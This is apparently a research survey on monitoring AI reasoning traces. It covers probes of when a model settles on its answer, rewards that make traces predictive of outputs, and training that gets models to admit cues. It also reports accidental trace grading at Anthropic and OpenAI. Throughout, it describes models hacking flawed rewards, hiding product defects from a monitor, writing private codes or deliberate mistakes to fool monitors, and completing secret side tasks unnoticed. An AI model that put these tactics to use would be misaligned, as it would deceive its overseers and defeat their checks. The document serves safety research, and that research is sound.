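If phrases such as "wait" and "actually" reflect real changes in a model's beliefs, they should be rarer in traces where the answer was never in doubt. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor label every step in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. About one step in 50 was labelled in these responses, compared with one in 22 in the rest.

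The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. The counts do not support that, because the rate in the confident responses was a little under half the rate in the others.

The timing of backtracking is even less clear. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to backtrack in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and with GPT-OSS the wording tended to change before the probe's confidence did. Backtracking is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about a question, but a poor guide to when its answer changed.

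A probe that detects an early answer can also save computation. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. In the main text, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper does not reconcile these figures with those in the abstract, but both sets show larger savings on the easier questions.

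### Where in the trace the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced a model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in the model's confidence in its answer, p_i − p_(i−1), where p_i is the confidence after sentence i. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the answer tended to settle abruptly.

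Gemma 4 reached the boundary after 13–23% of its trace, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The model mattered more than the difficulty of the questions, which seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' result. This may be partly because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where very early commitment is most likely.

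They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, while altering 20% of those after it left the answer unchanged in 95%. But altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so text that is no longer needed to reach the answer can still influence it.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model settles on an answer internally with when it writes that answer down, step by step, in nine open models on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to show which words are most probable at that stage. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and checked at each step whether the text had stated that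 answer yet. Alignment is the share of steps on which the two signals agree. If a model commits at step 3 of 10 and states the answer at step 8, the signals agree on steps 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, so alignment is 50%.

Average alignment was 61.9%. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58.0% were what Li and colleagues call confabulated steps, where the internal signal hardly moves. They interpret these as text written after the model has committed to an answer, but the definition also covers steps where the answer has appeared in the text and the internal signal is still low. An estimated 85% of confabulated steps came from responses where the model had not committed at least two steps before stating the answer, so the 58% figure probably overestimates the share of mismatches written after an early decision.

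The signal also follows the correct answer rather than the model's own, so a model that settles early on a wrong answer looks uncommitted. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids this by tracking the answer the model eventually gives.

In a more direct test, Li and colleagues cut traces at a confabulated step and had the model answer immediately. It was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut the same traces at random. That comparison favours the confabulated steps, because they chose the one where the correct answer was most probable. Compared with a cut one or two steps away, the advantage was 2.8 points. This smaller advantage reached 8 points on a set of logic puzzles but disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. This fits Boppana and colleagues' view that later text is most dispensable on easy tasks.

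### Trace length and problem difficulty

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested whether longer traces reflect harder problems. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it. They measured each maze's difficulty exactly, by the number of operations A* needs to solve it. A model that imitated A* faithfully would produce a trace of matching length.

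The model solved 80% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, and its trace lengths roughly followed those of A*. On grids with no obstacles, it solved only 5 of 100, and some traces ran to the 32,000-token limit. On mazes built by a very different method, the researchers saw no relationship between trace length and difficulty. They conclude that length reflects how familiar a problem is more than how hard it is. They give scatter plots but no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how weak the relationship was.

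The experiment shows that a model can produce a long trace on an easy problem. It does not show performative reasoning in the sense used here, because Palod and colleagues did not measure when the model settled on its route. A very long trace on an empty grid could equally come from a search that went wrong.

### Whether a decodable answer is a decision

A probe may detect the option a model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose, because the activations just before the model writes an option's name must contain that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on a synthetic reasoning task by reading activations just before the model mentioned a wrong option. Their probe identified the upcoming word 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With a different model and probe on MMLU questions,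 the eventual answer was much easier to read than the next option. The criticism therefore does not overturn Boppana and colleagues' result, but it gives good reason to check a probe against forced answers.

Forced answering has a weakness of its own, because it may extract a guess that the model would have gone on to reconsider.

Information that can be decoded from a model's activations does not necessarily control its output. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a probe to decode answers before any reasoning had begun, then changed those answers by pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found. By contrast, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could decode the carried digits in addition problems, but altering them rarely changed the sum as expected.

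Models do not always commit to an answer early. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision no better than a text-only classifier. By the end, the probe's predictions were almost perfect.

### What trace rewards these models received

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on either model's traces. This suggests that the GPT-OSS models, at least, were not rewarded for writing what looks like careful deliberation. Such a reward would have made the findings unsurprising.

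DeepSeek-R1 was trained with rewards that depended on its reasoning traces. Besides the reward for language consistency, the DeepSeek-R1 paper describes a harmlessness reward that considered both the reasoning and the reply. Neither rewarded prolonged deliberation, though either could have affected the style of the traces. The distilled models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's responses, so they may have inherited any such effects. Palod and colleagues' model was trained without rewards.

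GPT-OSS is thus the clearest evidence that performative text can arise without a trace reward. One plausible cause is that an output reward reinforces long reasoning on hard problems, and the model then reasons at length on easy ones too. Boppana and colleagues also prompted for a step-by-step analysis and ran GPT-OSS at its high reasoning setting, both of which encouraged long traces.

To show that a trace reward caused performative text, researchers would therefore need to compare the model with one trained in the same way but with the output reward alone. The elaborate but flawed reasoning that Tiwari and colleagues' solver wrote under a PRM needs this comparison too. The two models should also be similarly accurate, because Boppana and colleagues found that more capable models settle on answers earlier. A reward that made a model more capable could thus make its traces look more performative.

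Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but this comparison is only a partial substitute because the two differ in their whole training process. Alignment hardly changed at 7 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 points at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 points at 32 billion. Without one unusual benchmark, the drop at 32 billion was only 1.2 points.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, carried out matched runs. They used forced answers to find where a model could first give the correct answer, then trained a probe to recognise text written after that point. During GRPO training, a response with too much of this text received no reward, even if its answer was correct. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, tested on 131 LiveCodeBench problems.

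| Training | Traces flagged as performative | Accuracy | Average trace length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reward only | 26.7% | 21.4% | 12,382 |
| Output reward and length penalty | 37.4% | 22.9% | 11,349 |
| Output reward and probe filter | 7.6% | 18.3% | 11,875 |

With the output reward alone, the probe still flagged more than a quarter of the traces. The filter, which is a trace reward, removed most of the performative text. A length penalty shortened the traces but did not make them less performative. They appeared to become more performative, but this could be due to chance. Each figure comes from a single training run.

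The same probe shaped the training and scored the result, so the result needs an independent check. A GPT-4.1 judge without access to the probe's scores rated 73% of the filtered model's traces as faithful, up from 49%. The filter may also have reduced accuracy, since the model solved four fewer problems. Before filtering, the most performative third of traces had the right answer about 33% of the time, compared with about 9% for the least performative third. Withholding reward from performative traces therefore disproportionately withholds it from correct answers.

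### What the later text may be for

A model may still be checking its answer in the text it writes after the answer has settled. A check that confirms the answer leaves it unchanged, so an unchanged answer does not show that the model checked nothing. Li and colleagues reply that real checks should sometimes change the answer, and that this never happened during the confabulated steps in 314 responses. But they defined those steps by the absence of change, so they would not have counted a check that overturned the answer as a confabulated step. Scalena and colleagues also identify commitment in hindsight. If a model confidently reaches one answer and later drops it, they record the first answer as an intermediate guess.

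Early stopping gives a fairer estimate, because the decision to stop can't depend on what the rest of the trace would contain. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 3% of its correct answers when stopped early, so the omitted 68% of the text added little accuracy there. The loss can be much larger elsewhere. When Scalena and colleagues used a probe to stop Qwen3, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b early, the largest loss they report was on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where stopping early reduced accuracy from 97% to 86% and token use by only 6%.

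Deliberate checking can greatly improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues prompted models to verify each step after finishing their reasoning, one model's accuracy on 40 logic puzzles rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, though a different model's accuracy on another task fell from 87.5% to 65%. A model may also ignore the result of a check. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), models sometimes discussed the premise that should have decided the question but kept their early answer.

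The performative text in *Reasoning Theater* mostly delays a monitor. DeepSeek-R1's trace did eventually reveal its answer, so a monitor that reads the whole trace before an action takes effect may lose little. The delay does more harm when somebody uses the trace to judge how certain the model was or why it chose as it did. When *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* steered models towards wrong answers, some of them invented supporting facts, producing traces that accurately predicted the answer but gave false reasons for it.

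Late text can also contain the only remark that would alert a monitor to misbehaviour. For example, the date-sorting model might decide in its first few steps to store the answers but mention this only near the end. A reward that taught it to stop writing once it had decided would remove that mention without preventing the hack. Parekh and Goyal tested their filter's effect on padding and accuracy, but not whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour.

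## Rewarding traces that reveal what the output will be

Parekh and Goyal's filter withheld reward from traces that continued after the answer had settled. A developer could instead reward a trace for helping a reader predict the output. This reward targets monitorability directly and doesn't require a list of misbehaviours to look for. But as with other trace rewards, a model might earn it with text that is of little use to a monitor.

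### Measuring information in bits

The usual measure is conditional mutual information, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already knows the prompt:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here X is the prompt, Z is the trace, O is the output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose the date-sorting model writes a real function half the time and stores the answers the other half. A reader who has seen only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about which it will do. How much of that uncertainty the trace removes depends on how often each kind of trace occurs with each kind of code. The table below gives invented counts per 100 responses. In the last row, the model always stores the answers.

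| Trace and code | Plans function, writes function | Plans function, stores answers | Plans storage, writes function | Plans storage, stores answers | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 bits |
| Usually match | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.53 bits |
| Always match | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 bit |
| Always opposite | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always an open hack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 bits |

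When the trace and code usually match, a reader who guesses the code from the trace is still wrong 10% of the time. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty out of 1, so the trace provides 0.53 bits of information about the code.

The last two rows show why this quantity is an imperfect target. When the trace and code are always opposite, the information is highest, but a monitor that takes the text at face value is always wrong. The open hacker's traces carry no information because a monitor can predict what the model will do without them.

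### What a monitor needs

According to *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, monitoring can succeed only if the trace contains enough information about the property of interest and the monitor can extract it.

Anwar and colleagues, who took the idea for their coding task from OpenAI's experiment, turned the requirement for information into a bound. Let Y be the property, such as whether the code stores answers. They compared the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt, and proved that the gain in accuracy satisfies

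0 ≤ gain ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

with the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a trace carries 0.02 nats about hacking, for instance, reading it can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy. They also split the total information into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first term is information about the property, and the second is information about the rest of the output. A trace that lists variable names would predict much of the program's text without showing whether the program stores answers. So a trace must be informative about the output to help any monitor, but that may not be enough.

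Real monitors fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. They may misread what the trace implies about the output, for example because the trace uses a private code. Anwar and colleagues call this the information gap. Monitors may also predict the output correctly but misjudge it, for example by failing to recognise a table of stored answers as cheating. This is elicitation error. A model that monitors itself has no information gap, because it interprets the trace exactly as it does when writing the output. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models.

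### Turning information into a reward

GRPO makes the information cheap to estimate, because training already samples a group of traces for each prompt. The score compares how probable an output is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces in the group:

score of response i = log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log [average over k of P(o_i | x, z_k)]

Suppose a group has four traces, and one response's output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the score is log₂(0.8/0.3), or about 1.4 bits. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the score would be 0, no matter how good the reasoning was.

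Anwar and colleagues divided the score by the output's length, rescaled it, capped it and added it to the other rewards. The calculation uses only the model's probabilities, so it needs no labels or monitor.

### Three tasks with a loophole

They tested this information reward on three tasks with flawed output rewards. On the coding task, described earlier, a model can pass the two visible tests without solving the problem. On a set of hard mathematics problems, any negative number earns as much as the correct answer. On the last task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, any statement that compiles earns the reward, even a trivial one.

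The table gives averages over the last 100 training steps for models with 7 billion parameters. The final column, calculated from the hacking rate, is the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything.

| Task | Reward | Hacking | Genuine success | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Task | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Coding | Task + monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
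| Coding | Task + monitor + information | 11.9% | 71.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Mathematics | Task | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Mathematics | Task + monitor + information | 1.3% | 19.0% | 94.3% | 98.7% |
| Lean | Task | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean | Task + monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Lean | Task + monitor + information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% | 74.2% |

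Adding the information reward greatly reduced hacking on all three tasks. This is strong evidence that a trace reward can improve behaviour, since nothing in the information reward refers to hacking.

This is probably because the three rewards together make honest work the easiest way to score well. On the mathematics task, a model can attach an arbitrary negative number to any trace, but it earns no information reward if the number doesn't follow from the trace. If the trace announces the number, the monitor may flag it. A model that derives its answer in the trace avoids both problems.

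The evidence that the remaining hacks became easier to detect is much weaker. Monitor accuracy rose, but a monitor that never flags anything would also have become more accurate, because there was less hacking. On the coding task, the two accuracies are within a point of each other both with and without the information reward. On the Lean task, the real monitor did worse than one that never flags anything, so it must have raised many false alarms. Separate detection and false alarm rates would have been more useful.

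Anwar and colleagues also didn't test the information reward without the monitor reward in their main experiments. They tried it only with a 3-billion-parameter model on the coding task, where the monitor missed fewer hacks but raised more false alarms than with the task reward alone.

They also trained models with a reward for leading the monitor to the correct verdict, which requires knowing that verdict. The final hacking rates were 5% on the coding task, 1% on the mathematics task and 6% on the Lean task. The information reward, which uses no labels, came fairly close to these rates on the coding and mathematics tasks, but on the Lean task hacking was four times as common as with the verdict reward.

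The information reward has drawbacks. Models trained with it succeeded genuinely 71%, 19% and 23% of the time, compared with 78%, 24% and 34% for models trained on a correct task reward, although a developer with a flawed reward doesn't have the correct one available. When the information reward was set too high, the 3-billion-parameter model often failed to write even code that hacked the tests, and earned its reward with degenerate text.

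A language model also rated, from 0 to 4, how fully each trace covered the reasoning behind the output. The information reward raised this rating from 1.7 to 2.6 on the coding task and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the Lean task. However, a high rating is poor evidence that a trace is honest. On the mathematics task, the model trained without this reward scored 3.3, even though 97% of its answers were hacks and the monitor missed nearly all of them.

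### Private codes

The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so it cannot distinguish plain English from a code that only the model understands. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations, such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and for making the monitor predict that the model would fail. Without the information reward, the model learned to leave steps out of its trace. The monitor rejected nearly every trace, but the model's accuracy also fell from almost 100% to about 60%.

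With the information reward added, five runs ended in three ways. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out nearly every step. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, for example by writing mistakes into the trace and ignoring them when it answered. In the fifth, the monitor had instructions to tolerate missing steps, and the model wrote traces in something like a private code. That run had by far the highest information score, but the model could no longer solve the equations.

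Private codes thus seem hard for a small model to learn, but the information reward does not discourage them. The researchers suggest computing the probabilities with a different model, so that text it could not interpret would earn little reward, but they did not test this.

### A separate training stage

A developer could also apply the information reward after other training has finished. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested this as a separate stage with no task reward and no monitor. They added a cap on the information score within each group, so that improving the least informative traces matters most. They also added a limit on how much the model could change the output that follows a given trace, to discourage new private codes.

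The limit uses the chi-squared divergence:

divergence = sum over outputs of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

Suppose a trace used to lead to a real function 90% of the time and to stored answers 10% of the time. If the probabilities shift to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.11. If they swap to 10% and 90%, it is 7.1. The researchers mostly set the average limit between 0.4 and 1, which leaves little room for such reversals. The model can still change which traces it writes, which can change its behaviour.

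An informative trace can therefore arise in two ways, and the reward favours neither. The model may keep hacking and produce a trace that reveals it, which the researchers call revelation, or it may switch to a different kind of trace and behave differently, which they call replacement.

They tested the stage on models that had lost monitorability in three different ways, starting with a coding model that had learned to hack without alerting a monitor. These are the coding model's results on new problems.

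| Model | Hacking | Correct programs | Hacks flagged | False alarms | Unflagged hacks per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 85 |
| Information reward, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 5 |
| Information reward with limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 17 |

Here the rates are separate, and detection clearly improved. With the limit in place, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Training without the limit left fewer unflagged hacks, but about two thirds of the programs then failed even the visible tests.

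To find out how the behaviour had changed, Anwar and colleagues gave the new model's traces to the old hacking model and had it write the code. The old model solved 47.6% of the problems from these traces, compared with 12.0% from its own. The new model solved 48.2% from the same traces. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from writing different traces. This is the case in the earlier date-sorting table where behaviour follows the trace.

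The next model, GPT-OSS-120B, played a customer-support agent for a fictional company. Training on synthetic documents had taught it to hide product defects, and further documents about a monitor had taught it to keep the deception out of its traces. Before the new stage, it denied known defects in 55.6% of relevant responses, and a monitor detected 39.5% of these denials. Afterwards, it denied them in 24.5%, and the monitor detected 93.1%. The detection rate rose just as much in scenarios that produced denials both before and after, so the change in which scenarios led to deception does not explain the rise. However, the denial rate varied widely between runs, and 200 steps earlier it had been lower, at 14.1%.

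For the final case, the researchers had trained the original GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. On GPQA-Diamond, this cut the median trace from 881 tokens to 261 and lowered a monitorability rating, which combines coverage with legibility, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new stage raised the rating to 3.66 with a median of 384 tokens, recovering 56% of the loss in monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, which the new stage had not trained on, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

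Shortening the traces had cut accuracy on AIME from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the new stage raised it to 64.2%. The new stage also raised accuracy on the other two tests by one or two points.

### Models with undamaged traces

Applying the stage to a model whose traces are already in good condition achieves less. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B without any shortening.

| Test | Monitorability rating | Median trace length in tokens | Accuracy |
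|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 → 3.844 | 881 → 1,269 | 50.4% → 49.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 → 3.968 | 258 → 347 | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| AIME | 3.869 → 3.878 | 2,646 → 3,331 | 77.9% → 80.8% |

The ratings were already close to the maximum of 4, so they had little room to rise. The main drawback is that the traces became 26–44% longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, so the extra length may account for some or all of the gain.

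A smaller model improved more on safety tests. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests, then had monitors read part of a trace and predict whether the response would be safe. Balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, is 50% for guessing. It rose by 3 to 11 points, depending on the monitor and the requests, including a rise from 63.8% to 74.6% for the better monitor on one set. Unsafe responses became less common on two of the three sets and slightly more common on the third.

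The researchers also tested whether the reward made more of the trace affect the answer. They sampled continuations from successive points in each trace and looked for stretches that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of traces with at least one such stretch rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, which could easily be chance. On a set of ethical judgments with a hint in the prompt, it rose from 24% to 32%, but the traces more than doubled in length and the influential stretches made up a smaller share of the text. This is weak evidence that the reward makes reasoning less performative.

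### Training models to admit an influence

Other methods teach the model to mention a known influence on its answer. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions with cues pointing to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. They collected cases where a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the model did not mention the cue in its trace. They then had another model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue and trained Llama to imitate the edited versions, a method they call verbalisation fine-tuning.

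The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning with a flawed output reward that favoured following cues, including five kinds that the fine-tuning had not covered. They compared it with an unprepared model and one that had learned to ignore cues. The first two result columns cover the five new kinds of cue.

| Preparation | Cue-following that the trace admits | Undetected hacks, share of all responses | Accuracy on questions without cues |
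|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% | About 65% |
| Learning to ignore cues | 1% | 99% | About 60% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 94% | 6% | About 63% |

All three models learned to follow the cues almost every time, so the fine-tuning did not prevent hacking. But it made the hacking visible, with little loss of accuracy compared with no preparation. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model admitted to 43% of its cue-following on the new kinds of cue. That rate more than doubled during reinforcement learning, even though the reward depended only on the answers. As with reward description training, an output reward reinforced candid traces once the model had started writing them. Training the model to ignore cues made oversight worse, because the flawed reward brought the behaviour back without the admissions.

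In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a trace for helping a reader predict what the model would do in a different situation. In their main test, the model answers a question that contains a cue. Another model, the simulator, reads the question, the trace and the answer, and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is correct. Otherwise, the first model rewrites the trace up to ten times to try to make the simulator succeed. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

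On a set of logical entailment questions, the share of cue-influenced answers that a monitor detected rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it was not. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed without mentioning the suggestion as a reason. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and still agreed with the user. As with verbalisation fine-tuning, the model became more open about its behaviour, but the behaviour did not improve.

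Task accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Rewriting also worked better than selecting good traces from several samples. It reached the same monitoring score in about two hours instead of more than ten and left the traces about as long as before.

In the comparison reported in the paper on counterfactual simulation training, that method raised the geometric mean of the two monitoring rates by 27 points, while verbalisation fine-tuning raised it by 5. This may be partly because simulation training also penalises a trace for blaming a cue that had no effect. The comparison may understate the benefit of verbalisation fine-tuning, whose largest gains in Turpin and colleagues' experiment came during later reinforcement learning.

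With either method, the developer still has to choose what to test. Hase and Potts found that the monitoring score rose only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. When they replaced cues with more varied changes to the question, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the datasets this happened because the answers became more predictable, not because the traces helped. Training on one kind of change did not carry over to the other.

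*Learning to Be Monitored* also trained models on pairs of prompts with and without an added influence, using imitation, monitor-based rewards and self-distillation. Monitorability generally improved, but the paper's two scores for it sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

### Stating the answer and omitting the motive

A trace can earn the full information reward without revealing why the model gave its answer, a loophole that these methods partly close. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 responses gave a hinted answer, and the hint accounted for about 60 of them. If there are only two possible answers and every trace opens by stating the one that will be given, the prompt leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and the opening line removes all of it. Adding "because the note in the prompt favours A" would earn no further reward, although a monitor needs that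 information to tell whether the hint caused the answer. Without it, the monitor can only estimate a 75% chance that a hinted answer was due to the hint, which it could have worked out from the answer alone.

The mathematics has the same limit, because it requires the property Y to depend only on the prompt and the output. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when a monitor looks for properties of the computation that produced the output.

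How much this matters depends on the misbehaviour. If a trace contains a draft of the stored answers, the draft exposes the hack to the monitor before the code is finished. But a draft of a biased verdict may not expose the bias. Yan and Hewitt's judging traces often ended with the scores the model was about to give, which made the output easy to predict but did not reveal the preference for Gemini.

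Anwar and colleagues checked for copying in their three original tasks. With the information reward, traces contained no complete copies of the output on the coding task and fewer than usual on the mathematics task. On the Lean task, the share of traces containing the whole output rose from 0% to 53%. The researchers interpret these copies as drafts because they typically began more than halfway through the trace and the model sometimes revised them. Deleting the copied text changed monitor accuracy by less than 2 points on every task. This result offers limited reassurance, because deleting the text would also have had no effect on a monitor that never flagged anything.

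When GPT-OSS-120B was told in its prompt that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The information score rose by about a quarter, and the coverage rating fell from 3.8 to 3.5. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses, but the experiment shows that telling a model about the reward can make it repeat its answer more often.

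The customer-support experiment is the best evidence that an information reward can expose more than the answer. Its monitor saw only the customer's question and the trace, and was told to flag a response only if the trace showed that the model knew of a defect and planned to deny it. A trace that revealed only that the answer would be "no" would not have met that standard. However, the paper's ten sample traces from the retrained model all lead to honest answers, so readers cannot see how the model described its remaining deceptions. The predictions on harmful requests and the ratings of coverage and legibility do not test for motives.

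Hase and Potts's method addresses the loophole more directly. They ran a second simulator that saw the answer but not the trace, and its performance barely changed when they trained on cues. The improvement therefore came from something in the trace beyond the answer. A developer could use a similar test to expose the preference for Gemini, by asking what the verdict would have been with the company names swapped. But the developer would have to suspect that the names mattered, which an information reward doesn't require.

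## Traces graded by accident at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the experiments so far, researchers rewarded or penalised traces on purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI have also graded traces by mistake, while training models that they later released. These mistakes happened in much larger training runs than those in most of the experiments, but they are harder to learn from because there was seldom a comparison model and outsiders know only what the companies chose to publish.

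### Three incidents at Anthropic

The safety research organisation Redwood Research lists three incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4, the process that scored responses could read the traces, apparently because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. A technical error later exposed traces during the training of Claude Opus 4.6. The error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, but these were concentrated near the end of training, where Redwood thinks they could still have influenced the model's behaviour.

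Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a much larger error. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the code that computed the reward could read the trace. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

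The 8% figure is an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error created a trace reward, because code that can read a trace does not necessarily reward it. If the reward comes from a program that runs tests, the trace may make no difference. But in some cases the error exposed traces to preference models, which predict how much people would like a response and might well give a lower score to a trace that proposed cheating.

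Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task and checks whether a monitor notices. Mythos Preview completed the side task unnoticed in 3.8% of runs with long traces, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may not have contributed to this increase, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 doesn't cleanly isolate the error's effect either, because the same error affected Opus 4.6.

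In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well. This is good evidence that the model was not using a private code in its mathematical reasoning, but it is little evidence about whether the model had learned to leave things out, because a paraphrase leaves them out too.

A commenter on Redwood's post wondered whether the model's control over its traces differed between the affected tasks and software engineering. That comparison could be informative, since the error affected only three areas. But it would need an unaffected model as a baseline, because the tasks differ in other ways. Even then, finding no difference would not rule out damage, since obfuscation can spread to tasks outside training.

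### What OpenAI found

In its post on Anthropic, Redwood congratulated OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake. Using a system it had built to detect trace grading automatically, OpenAI scanned past training runs and found that some graders had read the traces of recent models. The graders were language models whose scores helped determine the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories, which are complete records of the model's attempts at tasks.

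OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood, which assessed them in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI had two main reasons for thinking the mistake did little damage.

It compared scores from graders that could see the trace with scores from graders that could not. These agreed about as often as scores from two graders that could not see the trace and had slightly different prompts, so seeing the trace made no more measurable difference than a small change to the prompt.

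The monitorability score, the product of a monitor's two accuracy rates, also stayed fairly steady during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the score was unaffected. That repeat is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in any of these incidents. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood's reviewer became more worried about deploying the models after learning that OpenAI had graded the traces, but the evidence removed about 80% of that added worry. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect, which had been a reasonable fear.

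### Rare disclosures

The reviewer mainly objects that both measurements could stay steady while something important disappeared from the traces. Suppose a model wrote in 0.1% of the affected trajectories that it wanted to gain power, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. The model could learn to stop writing this without otherwise changing its traces.

The comparison of graders would probably miss a grader that reacted to the trace in one case in a thousand, because two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on 3% of responses anyway.

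The monitorability score would probably miss it too, because it measures how well a monitor detects particular behaviours in test scenarios. Reading a sample of traces would not help much unless the sample was large. If a model mentions such a goal in 0.1% of traces, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 traces will contain no mention. It takes about 3,000 traces without a mention to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, and somebody would also need to know the rate before the grading began.

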